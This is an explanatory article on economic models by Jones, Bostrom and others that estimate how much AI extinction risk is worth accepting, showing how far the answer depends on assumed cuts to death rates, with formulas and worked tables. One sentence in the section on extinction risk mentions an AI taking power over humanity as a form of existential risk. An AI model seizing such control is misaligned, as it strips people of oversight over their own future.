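# How much AI is assumed to cut death rates in models of growth versus extinction risk, and how far the answer depends on it

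## The question these models ask and the quantities they need

Advanced artificial intelligence could speed up economic growth and cure diseases, but many researchers think it could also kill everyone. A small group of economic models calculates the largest chance of human extinction that would be worth accepting for the benefits. Most later work starts from a model by Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies long-run growth. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) presented the model as a working paper, and *American Economic Review: Insights* published it in 2024. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, approaches the same problem from the standpoint of people now alive. It compares launching an AI far more capable than humans with never launching it, and then with launching it later.

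Jones wanted to see which assumptions affect whether AI is worth the risk, not to settle the question. One of the most influential was how far AI would reduce deaths from ordinary causes. Changing that assumption can change the acceptable extinction risk several-fold.

### A bet on years of life

Bostrom compares the choice to that of a heart patient considering a dangerous operation. The patient will die fairly soon without surgery, but may die during the operation or gain many years from it.

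Suppose a person has 40 years left, roughly the average Bostrom assumes for people alive today. A treatment kills at once with probability x and otherwise leaves the person with 60 years. On average the treatment gives (1 − x) × 60 years, and refusing it gives 40. The two are equal when x is one third, so at any lower risk the person gains years on average by accepting. The break-even risk would be one in nine if the treatment added only five years, and one half if it doubled the remaining years to 80.

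In all three cases, the break-even risk equals 1 minus the ratio of years left without the treatment to years left with it. Only the ratio matters, so someone who has 10 years left and would have 20 if the treatment worked should also accept any risk below one half. This formula assumes that a year in the distant future is worth as much as next year, and that life after the treatment is exactly as good as life before it. The AI models use the same kind of bet but relax both assumptions.

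### Death rates and life expectancy

The death rate, m, is the yearly probability that a person dies of anything other than an AI catastrophe, such as heart disease, cancer or an accident. This rate is m0 without advanced AI and m1 after AI succeeds. Jones assumes that AI halves the rate, while Bostrom assumes that it falls far enough to give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

Both assume a constant death rate, m, meaning that the yearly chance of dying is the same at every age. The share of people still alive after t years is e^(−mt), and summing those shares over all future years gives a life expectancy of 1/m. A death rate of 1% a year means 100 years, and 0.5% means 200. The patient with 40 years left has a death rate of 2.5%. Individual lifespans vary widely around these averages. At 1% a year, half of people die within 69 years, but 37% are still alive after a century and about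 14% after two.

The assumption goes back to the economist Olivier Blanchard's 1985 "perpetual youth" model, in which nobody ages. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), a paper on how extinction risk affects the weight people give to the future, builds on Blanchard's model but acknowledges that the model is not fully realistic. Hall and Jones, in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007), began with the same simplification, called it "simple but unrealistic", and replaced it with age-specific death rates in their full model.

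A constant death rate is unrealistic. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) reports yearly death rates for 2025 of about 0.06% at ages 15 to 24, 0.84% at ages 55 to 64, and 12.8% at 85 and over, a two-hundredfold difference between the youngest and oldest of these groups. Jones's 1% rate implies a life expectancy of 100 years, whereas American life expectancy at birth was 79.0 years in 2024 (National Center for Health Statistics, 2026). A constant rate also implies that a ninety-year-old can expect to live as many more years as a newborn. The assumption does keep the algebra simple, because one number represents the whole state of medicine.

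### Extinction risk and the planner

Extinction risk, written δ, is the one-time probability that deploying advanced AI kills everyone. It is narrower than existential risk, the term in Jones's title. As *The Paradox of Doom* points out, existential risk also covers outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future, for instance to an AI that takes power. Jones's calculations concern only death. In the model with medical gains, δ is the probability that every human dies at the moment of deployment. (In a simpler model earlier in his paper, δ is a yearly risk that builds up for as long as the AI runs.)

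An imagined decision-maker, the planner, makes the choice. The planner adds up everyone's welfare over all future years and picks the option with the highest expected total. Being dead counts as zero and being alive as something above zero. If U0 is total welfare without AI and U1 is total welfare after AI succeeds, the planner deploys AI whenever (1 − δ) × U1 is greater than U0. The tolerable risk, δ*, is the extinction risk at which the planner is indifferent:

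δ* = 1 − U0/U1

This is the same rule as the patient's, with welfare in place of years. The number of people alive at the start multiplies both U0 and U1, so it cancels out. That is why an example with one patient can represent a decision about billions of people.

Jones's planner includes the welfare of everyone who will be born later, while Bostrom's counts only the welfare of people alive today. Philosophers call this existing-people view "person-affecting".

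### Discounting

Most economic models give less weight to welfare that arrives later. The net discount rate, r, is the yearly rate at which the planner discounts future welfare only because it comes later, minus the birth rate if the planner counts future people. Births add people who will enjoy the later years, which offsets part of the discount. Jones sets r at 1%.

Even without impatience on the planner's part, a benefit due in 50 years is worth less to someone who may not live to see it. In Blanchard's model, a constant death rate alone produces exponential discounting. Bostrom therefore warns against counting the risk of death twice. If a model already includes that risk, the discount rate should reflect only what he calls "pure time preference", a preference for sooner over later for its own sake.

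With both effects included, a steady stream of welfare for one person is worth 1/(r + m) years of present welfare. For the patient, a net discount rate of 1% reduces the 40 years to about 29 and the 60 years to 37.5. The break-even risk falls from 33% to 24% because the danger is immediate, while most of the treatment's benefit comes late.

### How much extra consumption is worth

AI may also make people richer, so the planner needs a scale on which to compare income with survival. Jones uses a standard formula for the welfare of one year lived at consumption c:

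u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ)

The constant ū sets how good it is to be alive at all. Curvature, γ, sets how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. When γ is 2, doubling a person's consumption cuts the value of their next dollar to a quarter. When γ is 1, the formula becomes a logarithm, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, without limit. When γ is above 1, a year of life can never be worth more than ū, however much people consume.

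The constant ū matters here because one of the options is death, and a higher ū makes staying alive more valuable relative to anything money can buy. In most of economics it would not matter, since adding the same amount to every option leaves people's choices unchanged. Nobody can observe ū directly, so Jones infers it from what people pay for safety.

### The value of a year of life

Governments that regulate roads, air quality or medicines put a dollar figure on preventing a death, called the value of a statistical life. It is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person. *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*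 (Jones 2025) uses this sum to argue for large spending on AI safety.

In the 2023 paper, Jones values the life of a 40-year-old American who might live 40 more years at $10 million, or $250,000 per year of life. Consumption per person was about $40,000, so a year of life is worth a little over six years of average consumption, which Jones rounds to 6. This ratio is v, the value of a year of life. In the notation above, it equals u(c) divided by the product of c and the value of one more unit of consumption. It exceeds 1 because the last dollar people spend is worth less to them than the first dollars, which buy food and shelter.

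The two inputs have to come from about the same date. Consumption of $40,000 fits 2016 and 2017 in the US Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal consumption expenditures per capita* (2026), when the official value of a statistical life was near $10 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for 2025, when consumption per person was $61,285. Spreading the $14.2 million over 40 years and dividing by consumption gives a ratio of 5.8, so Jones's 6 is still about right. In the 2025 paper, however, Jones kept the $10 million but updated consumption to $56,000, which would lower the ratio to about 4.5. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) still uses $10 million.

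Dividing by 40 also gives the fortieth year the same value as the first. Discounting later years at 1% a year would raise the value of a present year to about $303,000, or 7.6 years of consumption. A range of roughly 4.5 to 7.6 therefore seems fair. The choice within it matters mainly for income gains, because a planner who values a year of life more will accept less risk for extra consumption.

The ratio is for an average American, and it rises with wealth. At γ = 2, Jones's formula gives 2.5 for someone with half the average consumption and 13 for someone with twice the average, each measured in years of that person's own consumption. An extra thousand dollars means much more to the poor, as Jones said in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR). Poorer people or countries might reasonably accept a larger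 gamble for growth.

### Why longer lives count for more than higher incomes

If v is 6 and γ is 2, the constant ū is 7. With today's average consumption set to 1, a year of life has a welfare of 6, which would rise to 6.5 if consumption doubled and to 7 if it were infinite. For the patient with 40 years left, ignoring discounting, unlimited wealth for life is therefore worth as much as 46.7 years at today's living standard, a gain of less than seven years. The treatment that adds 20 years is worth three times that gain. Extra consumption adds less because it cannot raise the welfare of a year above 7, whereas total welfare grows in proportion to the years lived. Jones describes reductions in mortality as "in the same units" as extinction risk, since both change the chance of being alive.

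The idea comes from Hall and Jones, who wanted to explain why the share of resources Americans spend on health rose from 5.2% in 1950 to 15.4% in 2000. As people get richer, a third car or another television adds little, but another year of life gives them another year to enjoy everything they already have. When γ is above 1, the value of a year of life grows faster than income. Hall and Jones projected that the best share to spend on health would probably pass 30% by the middle of this century.

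Spending has not followed that path. Coey (2026), who applies the argument to an economy with advanced AI, notes that the US health share has risen only from about 16% in 2007 to about 18%. This is weaker evidence against Hall and Jones than it seems, because their projection also depends on more spending buying more years of life. They wrote that if medicine could do nothing for people past 100, the share would stop rising however highly people valued life. Slow growth could mean that people value extra years less than Hall and Jones assumed, or that more spending would buy few of them.

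The theory also does not prove that added years keep their full value. Hall and Jones mention a variant in which doubling the length of a life less than doubles satisfaction with it, and Bostrom tests a similar one. The difference may be modest for a gain of 20 years but could be large for a gain of several centuries.

### Now or never, and now or later

Jones makes a now-or-never comparison, in which the planner either deploys AI immediately, with whatever risk it carries, or never deploys it. Bostrom starts with the same comparison, then moves to a now-or-later one, in which the planner chooses a date. Waiting gives safety research time to lower the extinction risk, but people keep dying in the meantime. *‘The AI Dilemma’* (Houlden, 2024), a summary and extension of Jones's paper for non-economists, adds the option of a pause.

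The two comparisons can give different advice about the same risk. Suppose the patient's treatment carries a 20% chance of death today and gives survivors 60 more years. Having the treatment is better than never having it, because it gives 48 years on average instead of 40. Now suppose a better surgeon will reduce the risk to 19% next year. The patient has a 2.5% chance of dying during the wait, but otherwise lives through the year and can then have the treatment. Waiting gives about 48.4 years on average, slightly more than having the treatment now. If the risk stayed at 20%, waiting would give about 47.8 years, and the patient should not delay.

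The tolerable risk from a now-or-never model is therefore the most risk to accept when no safer date is available. Jones acknowledges this at the end of his paper. He says it may be best to hold back while safety work is still reducing the danger, and that his calculation applies once further delay would no longer help.

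## Computing the tolerable risk when AI halves the death rate

Only the more elaborate of Jones's two models includes medical gains. In the simpler one, a planner chooses how many years to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but could kill everyone in any of those years. Another year is worth the risk as long as v, the value of a year of life, is below the growth rate divided by the yearly extinction risk. At a 1% yearly risk that ratio is 10, while v starts at 6 and rises as people get richer.

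How long the planner runs the AI depends on the curvature γ. When γ is 1, consumption has to grow 55-fold before v reaches 10 and the planner stops. That takes 40 years, with a total extinction risk of 33%. When γ is 2, consumption has to grow by only 57%, so the planner stops after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio drops to 5, which is below today's v, so the planner never switches the AI on, whether γ is 1, 2 or 3.

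The simpler model needs a figure for the yearly risk, and nobody has a good one. Jones describes his own values of 1% and 2% as "completely made up". The model with medical gains instead starts from assumed benefits and calculates the largest one-time extinction risk they would justify. Readers can then compare that figure with their own estimate of the danger.

### Total welfare as a formula

Total welfare in this model is

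U = ∫ e^(−ρt) × N(t) × u(c(t)) dt, with t running from 0 to infinity.

For each future year t, the planner multiplies one person's welfare, u(c), by the number of people alive, N, and then by e^(−ρt), which gives later years less weight. Here ρ is the discount rate for time alone, before any adjustment for births. The integral adds up the results for all years.

The population starts at N0 and grows at the birth rate b minus the death rate m, so N(t) = N0 × e^((b−m)t). Consumption per person grows at rate g, so with today's average set to 1, it is e^(gt) after t years. Multiplying the population by the discount factor e^(−ρt) gives N0 × e^(−(ρ−b+m)t). Since the net discount rate r is ρ − b, this equals N0 × e^(−(r+m)t). The death rate therefore adds to the rate at which later years are discounted, as in Blanchard's model.

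When γ is above 1, the welfare of a year has two parts:

u(c(t)) = ū − e^(−(γ−1)gt)/(γ − 1)

The constant ū is the ceiling, the welfare of a year with infinite consumption. The other part is the shortfall, the amount by which a year falls below the ceiling because consumption is finite. The shortfall shrinks as the economy grows. Both parts are now simple exponentials, and the area under e^(−kt) from zero to infinity is 1/k. Applying that to each part gives Jones's solution:

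U(g, m) = N0 × [ ū/(r + m) − 1/((γ − 1) × (r + m + (γ − 1)g)) ]

The first term is the total welfare of a population that is infinitely rich from the first day. The second is the total shortfall from that level. Faster growth reduces the shortfall but doesn't change the first term, so growth alone can't raise total welfare above ū/(r + m). A lower death rate raises that limit.

If growth is g0 without AI and g1 after AI succeeds, the rule for the tolerable risk becomes

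δ* = 1 − U(g0, m0)/U(g1, m1)

The formula depends on some strong simplifications. The birth rate stays constant forever, with or without AI. The growth and death rates are also constant, except for one jump on the day the planner deploys AI, so the full medical benefit arrives at once. The formula also requires r + m to be positive, because otherwise total welfare would be infinite and the planner could not compare the options.

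### One case by hand

Jones sets r at 1% and v at 6. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year, the American average over the past 150 years, and the death rate is 1%. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year, a high figure he chose to give AI the benefit of the doubt. With γ at 2, the ceiling ū is 7, as before.

The calculation needs only a few divisions. Welfare here is per person alive at the start.

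| | First term | Shortfall | Total welfare | Tolerable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 7/0.02 = 350 | 1/0.04 = 25 | 325 | – |
| AI, death rate stays at 1% | 7/0.02 = 350 | 1/0.12 = 8.3 | 341.7 | 4.9% |
| AI, death rate falls to 0.5% | 7/0.015 = 466.7 | 1/0.115 = 8.7 | 458.0 | 29.0% |

A year at today's living standard has a welfare of 6, so the total without AI is equivalent to about 54 such years for each person now alive. Growth of 10% raises that to 57 years, and halving the death rate as well raises it to 76, a total welfare of 458.0. With a 29% extinction risk, a planner has a 71% chance of getting that total, which is worth 325 on average, the same as the total without AI.

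Growth of 10% removes two thirds of the shortfall, but that adds only 16.7 to total welfare. Halving the death rate adds 116.7 to the first term, seven times as much. The shortfall rises from 8.3 to 8.7 because people who live longer spend more years with finite consumption.

### The full set of results

Jones repeated the calculation for three values of γ. He also replaced 10% growth with infinite growth, which he calls a singularity, meaning that AI makes consumption infinite immediately. The tolerable risks in his 2023 working paper are:

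| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth, death rate 1% | 10% growth, death rate 0.5% | Infinite growth, death rate 1% | Infinite growth, death rate 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The formula above reproduces all twelve figures. When γ is 2 or more, halving the death rate raises the tolerable risk far more than going from 10% to infinite growth does. At γ = 2, the increases are 24.1 and 2.2 percentage points, and at γ = 3 they are 24.6 and 0.7 points.

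This comparison sets infinite consumption, the most that growth could provide, against a halving of the death rate, which is less than medicine could potentially achieve. Jones calls the halving a large change, since it doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, but he chose the figure to show how the model behaves and did not estimate it from medical evidence. He argues that an AI able to raise growth to 10% would surely produce medical advances too. That makes some fall in the death rate plausible but does not establish its size.

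In the top row, by contrast, γ is 1.01 and the ceiling ū is 106, compared with a welfare of 6 for a year today, so growth can raise welfare a great deal. Going from 10% to infinite growth then adds 58 percentage points to the tolerable risk, and halving the death rate adds 22. When γ is 1 or lower, there is no ceiling, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds that result unappealing and notes that many economists focus on values above 1.

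If AI halves the death rate but leaves growth at 2%, the tolerable risk is 28.3% at γ = 1.01, 25.8% at γ = 2 and 25.4% at γ = 3. If AI instead raises growth to 10% with no health gain, the figures are 35.0%, 4.9% and 1.9%. Curvature therefore greatly affects the value of growth but has very little effect on the value of longer life. Someone who is unsure about γ can still be fairly sure of the tolerable risk for an AI whose main benefit is medical.

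Jones's table has no rows between γ = 1.01 and γ = 2, and growth loses most of its influence in that range. Growth of 10% and a halved death rate are worth the same when γ is about 1.08. Once γ passes about 1.3, even infinite growth is worth less than halving the death rate. At γ = 1.5 with 10% growth, halving the death rate raises the tolerable risk from 10.3% to 33.7%.

### Why infinite growth is worth so little

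At γ = 2, infinite growth with no health gain removes the whole shortfall of 25 from a maximum of 350. The tolerable risk is 25/350, or one in fourteen. Jones's formula for this case, rearranged slightly, has two factors:

δ* = 1/(1 + (γ − 1)v) × (r + m0)/(r + m0 + (γ − 1)g0)

The factor on the left is the share of the best possible year's welfare that people lack today. With γ at 2 and v at 6, a year has a welfare of 6 out of a possible 7, so the share is one seventh. The factor on the right, here one half, is the part of that gap that would remain, averaged over the discounted future, if the economy kept growing at its ordinary rate. Without AI, consumption would still grow 2% a year and double about every 35 years. An AI that makes everyone infinitely rich therefore adds only the gains that ordinary growth would have delivered later or not at all.

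Both factors get smaller as γ rises. At γ = 3 they are 1/13 and 1/3, so the tolerable risk is 2.6%. A higher v also reduces it. As v rises from 4.5 to 7.6, the range discussed earlier, the tolerable risk for infinite growth at γ = 2 falls from 9.1% to 5.8%. With 10% growth and a halved death rate, it falls only from 30.2% to 28.3%.

All of this assumes that AI cannot raise the ceiling on how good a year of life can be. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’* mentions an objection by the economist Philip Trammell, who points out that new products change what money can buy. Even an infinitely rich person a thousand years ago could not have bought antibiotics or recorded music. The best possible year is probably better now than it was then, and an AI that invents new goods could improve it further.

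According to the formula, at γ = 2 and 10% growth, with no change in the death rate, AI would have to raise the ceiling at once from 7 to about 9.3, an increase of a third, to justify the same 29% risk as halving the death rate. It is hard to judge whether new goods could make the best possible life a third better, and Jones's method can't settle this because it sets ū from what people pay for safety today. The objection weakens the claim that growth is worth only a few percent of extinction risk, but it doesn't reduce the value of longer lives, since a higher ceiling would, if anything, make each added year better.

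### A shortcut

When γ is 2 or more, a much simpler formula comes close to Jones's answer. Suppose a year of life has the same welfare, u, whatever happens to growth. Total welfare is then N0 × u/(r + m), and both N0 and u cancel out of the ratio:

δ* ≈ 1 − (r + m1)/(r + m0) = (m0 − m1)/(r + m0)

The tolerable risk is the fall in the death rate divided by the rate at which discounting and deaths together reduce the value of later years without AI. With Jones's numbers, this is 0.5% divided by 2%, or 25%. His own figures for 10% growth are 26.5% at γ = 3 and 29.0% at γ = 2.

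For the heart patient, the shortcut gives the same 24% as the earlier calculation with discounting. It also shows why doubling life expectancy does not justify a 50% risk. At a 1% discount rate, a life expectancy of 100 years is worth 50 years of present welfare and one of 200 years is worth 66.7, so the treated life is only a third more valuable.

The shortcut never gives a higher tolerable risk than the full formula, as long as AI does not slow growth or raise the death rate, because extra consumption can only add to the benefits. Multiplying survival probabilities gives a closer estimate that includes the consumption gain. At γ = 2, the planner would accept a chance of survival as low as 75% for the health gain alone, using the shortcut, and 95.1% for the growth alone. Multiplying these gives 71.3%, or a tolerable risk of 28.7%, compared with the exact 29.0%. At γ = 3, the same method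 gives a tolerable risk of 26.4%, compared with the exact 26.5%. The method is exact when growth is infinite.

The shortcut works badly when γ is close to 1. At γ = 1.01 it still gives 25%, less than half of Jones's 57.2%, and multiplying the probabilities gives only 51.3%. Consumption gains are large in that case and keep growing, so people who live longer collect more of them. A formula that treats longer life and higher consumption separately leaves out this extra benefit.

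The shortcut also works in reverse, giving the medical progress needed to make a given risk tolerable. With r and m0 both at 1%, the yearly death rate must fall by 0.02 percentage points for each percentage point of extinction risk. A planner who thinks AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone would need the death rate to fall from 1% to 0.9%, which adds about 11 years to a life expectancy of 100.

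The shortcut depends only on the death rate without AI, the death rate with it and the net discount rate. It doesn't include the growth rate, v or γ, so the economic arguments about them don't affect the result. When a model gives a tolerable risk of around 25% for γ of 2 or more, that figure mostly reflects its assumptions about the two death rates and the net discount rate.

### How the paper changed between versions

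The figures above come from the November 2023 working paper. A Jones draft from September 2023 has the same welfare formula, inputs and twelve results. The two versions differ mainly in their response to the objection that the model might overvalue the health gain because, with a fixed birth rate, halving the death rate makes the population grow faster forever. The September draft uses the example of a world that lasts 10,000 years and has a million births a year, where halving the death rate doubles the steady population from 100 million to 200 million. The November paper uses a simpler example in which everyone lives for a fixed number of years. In both examples, a planner who does not discount accepts a risk of about 50%, so the large effect of longer lives does not depend on endless population growth.

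A more substantial change came in 2024, when Stanford's business school issued a revised working paper by Jones in April and the journal version followed in December. The 2023 paper uses a single rate, r, to discount both individuals' own futures and the welfare of later generations. The welfare function that Houlden describes uses two separate rates. It first adds up each person's welfare over a lifetime, using the rate at which individuals discount their own future and their risk of dying. It then adds up people by date of birth, using a social discount rate for later generations.

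The distinction lets a planner care equally about all generations while respecting individuals' preference for having good things sooner. If a year of life has constant welfare and the number of births is the same with and without AI, the social discount rate affects both totals equally and cancels out. The shortcut formula then stays the same, except that r is now the rate at which individuals discount their own lives. In Houlden's example, growth is infinite, life expectancy doubles from 100 to 200 years, and the individual rate is 1%. The tolerable risk is 25%, which he uses to explain why the revised results for γ of 2 and 3 seem to approach that number.

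The revised approach also reduces the value of growth. This calculation assumes that births continue at a constant rate from today and that both discount rates are 1%. With 10% growth and no health gain, a welfare function of the kind Houlden describes gives a tolerable risk of 2.2% at γ = 2 and 0.5% at γ = 3, less than half of the 2023 figures. Halving the death rate raises these to 26.7% and 25.4%. Growth counts for less because more of the total welfare belongs to people born decades from now, who would be rich even with 2% growth. The exact levels depend on the social discount rate and on how the welfare function counts people already alive.

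Jones's own later summaries are consistent with this. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones 2025), a set of lecture slides, gives a cutoff of "2% or less" without medical gains when γ is 2 or 3. This differs from the 2023 paper's 4.9% for γ = 2 but is close to what the revised function produces. The slides put the tolerable risk for halving the death rate at about 25% when γ is 3, even if the social discount rate falls to zero. Slides that Jones presented two months earlier give the same numbers. In the 2023 paper, by contrast, a very low discount rate pushed the tolerable risk for halving above 90%.

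In the SIEPR article, first published in May 2024, Jones wrote that halving the death rate raises the tolerable risk "from 4 percent to 25 percent or even more". His later slides give a figure lower than 4% for growth alone, but his figure for halving has stayed at roughly a quarter. Anyone quoting 29.0% or 26.5% should cite the November 2023 working paper and state the discount rate, because the journal version, *The AI Dilemma*, splits that rate in two.

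## Choosing the starting death rate and the size of the fall

The tolerable risk of 29% depends on the assumption that AI halves the death rate, which Jones chose for illustration. Other authors assume anything from no fall to a fall of 97%, and the risks they find tolerable range from well below 1% to 97% or more. They also start from different death rates, so part of the gap between their answers comes from the starting rate rather than from how much they expect of medicine.

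### The values in use

Jones suggests that AI might find cures for cancer and heart disease, and notes that it already helps with protein folding, drug discovery and evaluating images. His starting death rate of 1% and the halving are both round numbers, and he gives no source for the 1%.

Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. He gets this figure by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from global life expectancy at birth, about 73, and rounding. In the main one of the two cases he considers, AI leads to rejuvenation treatments that hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That rate is between 0.05% and 0.08% a year, and at 0.07% people could expect to live about 1,400 more years. He calls this conservative because most deaths at that age have external causes, and a very capable AI could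 also prevent many accidents and suicides.

In Bostrom's smaller case, AI adds only 20 years, perhaps because ageing itself remains untreated. He gives no medical basis for this figure and advises readers not to fixate on his specific numbers.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) includes no gain in health or lifespan from AI. Its planner weighs ordinary economic growth against much faster growth with some risk of extinction.

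| Source | Death rate without AI | Death rate after AI succeeds | Tolerable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growiec and Prettner | not modelled | no change | 0.28% |
| Jones | 1% (100 years) | 0.5% (200 years) | 29.0% |
| Bostrom, smaller gain | 2.5% (40 years left) | 1.7% (60 years left) | 33.3% |
| Bostrom, main case | 2.5% (40 years left) | 0.07% (1,400 years left) | 97.1% |

The results in the last column also reflect different discount rates. Growiec and Prettner's figure uses 3% a year, Jones's uses 1%, and Bostrom's two figures use none. That is why Bostrom's smaller cut in the death rate, of a third, justifies more risk than Jones's halving. At Jones's 1%, that cut would justify a 24% risk, as the heart patient's case showed.

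### What happens without a health gain

Growiec and Prettner assume that growth would be 1.75% a year without AI and could reach 30% with it. With a curvature of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, their planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. (One sentence in the paper gives 0.0028%, but the results table and the later discussion both give 0.28%.) Across all the growth and discount rates they tried at this curvature, the tolerable risk stays between 0.05% and 0.3%. With the original growth and discount rates, the tolerable risk falls to about 0.001% when curvature is 2 and rises to 45% when curvature is 1.

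They do discuss the missing benefit, treating a fall in the background risk of extinction as equivalent to Jones's fall in mortality. AI might lower that risk by, for example, designing vaccines or enforcing nuclear disarmament, and they acknowledge that this would always favour the gamble. But they add that AI could also raise the background risk, and that this risk is in any case several orders of magnitude smaller than the danger from a badly designed AI.

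The argument about size works for extinction but not for ordinary deaths. Growiec and Prettner put humanity's expected lifespan without AI at a few hundred thousand years or more, or perhaps 10 to 100 times shorter once nuclear and biological weapons are included. The background risk of extinction is then at most a few hundredths of a percent a year, whereas ordinary causes kill nearly 1% of people every year. A medical advance could therefore matter a lot even if it hardly changed that risk.

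It would matter a great deal in their own model. If one percentage point of the 3% discount rate represents ordinary deaths, and AI halves them, the tolerable risk at a curvature of 1.5 rises from 0.28% to about 17%, a sixtyfold increase. If ordinary deaths are added to the 3% instead, the tolerable risk rises to about 13%.

Leaving out the health gain only partly explains why Growiec and Prettner's figure is so low. For growth alone, Jones found a tolerable risk of 4.9% at a curvature of 2, several thousand times their figure. The main reason for the gap is that the two models place different values on staying alive. Growiec and Prettner assume that a year of life has zero welfare at a minimum level of consumption, which they describe as subsistence. Their published results are consistent with present consumption of about 47,000 times that minimum. The 47,000 appears to be annual consumption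 in dollars, which would put subsistence at one dollar a year.

With that scale, a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption at a curvature of 1.5 and about 47,000 at a curvature of 2, compared with Jones's 6. A planner with such values would not risk many lives for money. If a year of life were worth 6 years of consumption, the tolerable risk would rise from 0.28% to about 16% with no health gain, and to about 30% if AI also halved the ordinary death rate of 1%. The 0.28% is therefore a poor guide to what growth alone is worth, because it depends on a value of life far above what people's spending on safety suggests.

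Jones's 2025 paper on safety spending has no health gain in its baseline either. Jones assumes that someone will develop AI and calculates how much to spend on making it safer. If the extinction risk is 1% and half of it is preventable, Jones finds that the best amount to spend is 15.8% of national income a year for a decade. This result values each life at the usual $10 million and holds "even ignoring any benefits from A.I."

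His simulations vary the value of a life between $5 million and $15 million. The upper end allows for benefits of AI such as longer lives, and the lower end for the possibility that existing estimates are too high. The average is $10 million, so the simulations include no net gain overall. At $15 million, the best spending rises to 20.2% of national income. If the extra $5 million came entirely from added years worth $250,000 each, it would represent 20 more years of life, the same as Bostrom's smaller case.

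Jones also says that future generations may live longer, but he does not rely on this. In the variant that counts future generations, he values a future life at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old because a newborn has about twice as many years ahead.

A health gain thus has opposite effects in Jones's two papers. In the 2023 model it makes deploying AI more attractive relative to never deploying it, so the planner accepts more risk. In the 2025 model AI arrives anyway, and longer lives mean that extinction would destroy more, so the planner spends more on safety. These results are compatible, because someone could accept a 20% risk if the only alternative were no AI and still want to spend heavily on reducing that risk.

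### Bostrom's now-or-never rule

Bostrom's simplest model applies the heart patient's rule to everyone alive today. With a constant death rate, a person has 1/m0 years left without AI. If the launch kills everyone with probability δ and otherwise lowers the death rate to m1, the person has (1 − δ)/m1 years left on average. Setting the two equal gives

δ* = 1 − m1/m0

For his main case this is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1%. For the smaller gain it is 1 − 40/60, or 33.3%.

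A more general version allows for a change in the quality of life. If a year is worth q0 without AI and q1 after it succeeds, the expected totals are q0/m0 and (1 − δ) × q1/m1, and the tolerable risk becomes 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0). Bostrom calculates it for three levels of quality:

| Quality of life after AI | 60 years left | 1,400 years left |
|---|---|---|
| Same as today | 33.3% | 97.1% |
| Twice as good | 66.7% | 98.6% |
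| Ten times as good | 93.3% | 99.7% |

Quality and length are interchangeable under this rule, so 60 years that are twice as good count the same as 120 years at today's quality. When AI adds only 20 years of life, the tolerable risk depends mainly on how much better life becomes. When it adds more than a thousand, quality hardly matters because the tolerable risk is already close to its limit of 100%.

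Money alone could not double the quality of life in Jones's model. At a curvature of 2, even infinite consumption raises the welfare of a year only from 6 to 7. With that ratio, Bostrom's rule gives a tolerable risk of 42.9% for the 20-year gain, compared with the 66.7% in the table for doubled quality. A doubling would have to come from something else, such as the restored health and vigour that Bostrom describes.

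Under his rule, a small amount of medical progress would also offset a moderate risk, provided that later years count as much as earlier ones. People with 40 years left would break even on a 10% extinction risk if AI added 4.4 years to their lives, on a 20% risk if it added ten, and on a 90% risk if it added 360.

Small errors in Bostrom's inputs make little difference to his main result. The death rates he gives for healthy young adults imply 1,250 to 2,000 years of life, and across that range the tolerable risk varies only from 96.8% to 98.0%. His 40 remaining years may be slightly low, since anyone who has reached 30 has survived childhood and can expect to live past 73. With 45 years and the same gains, the results would be 96.8% and 30.8%.

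The main assumption to question is that AI could produce rejuvenation at all. If it did so only for some people, or only after several decades, 97% would be far too high for those who missed out.

### Three starting rates

The starting death rate differs widely depending on whether it is calculated from deaths per head, life expectancy at birth or the average number of years people have left. These statistics would all give the same rate if the yearly chance of dying really were the same at every age.

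Bostrom puts current deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. In a world of a little over 8 billion people, that is an annual death rate of about 0.75%. A life expectancy at birth of 73 years implies a constant rate of 1.4%, and an average of 40 remaining years implies 2.5%. Jones's 1% lies between the first two of these rates.

Deaths per head are low because the population is young. Births have long exceeded deaths, so a large share of people are at ages when few die. A rate of 0.75% would imply a life expectancy of 133 years, far higher than in any country.

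The rate based on remaining years is high for a different reason. The typical person has already lived about 30 years, which in reality leaves them fewer years to live. With a constant death rate, remaining life expectancy doesn't fall with age, so the only way to limit the average person to 40 more years is to raise the death rate at every age. A rate of 2.5% would mean about 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the actual number.

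The starting death rate affects the answer even when the proportional fall is the same. The table below uses Jones's formula with a curvature of 2, a net discount rate of 1%, and growth rising from 2% to 10%.

| Starting rate | Basis | Tolerable risk if AI halves the rate | Tolerable risk if the rate falls to 1/1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75% | Deaths per head of world population | 25.4% | 42.1% |
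| 1% | Jones | 29.0% | 49.6% |
| 1.4% | World life expectancy at birth | 33.0% | 57.7% |
| 2.5% | Bostrom's 40 remaining years | 40.0% | 71.8% |

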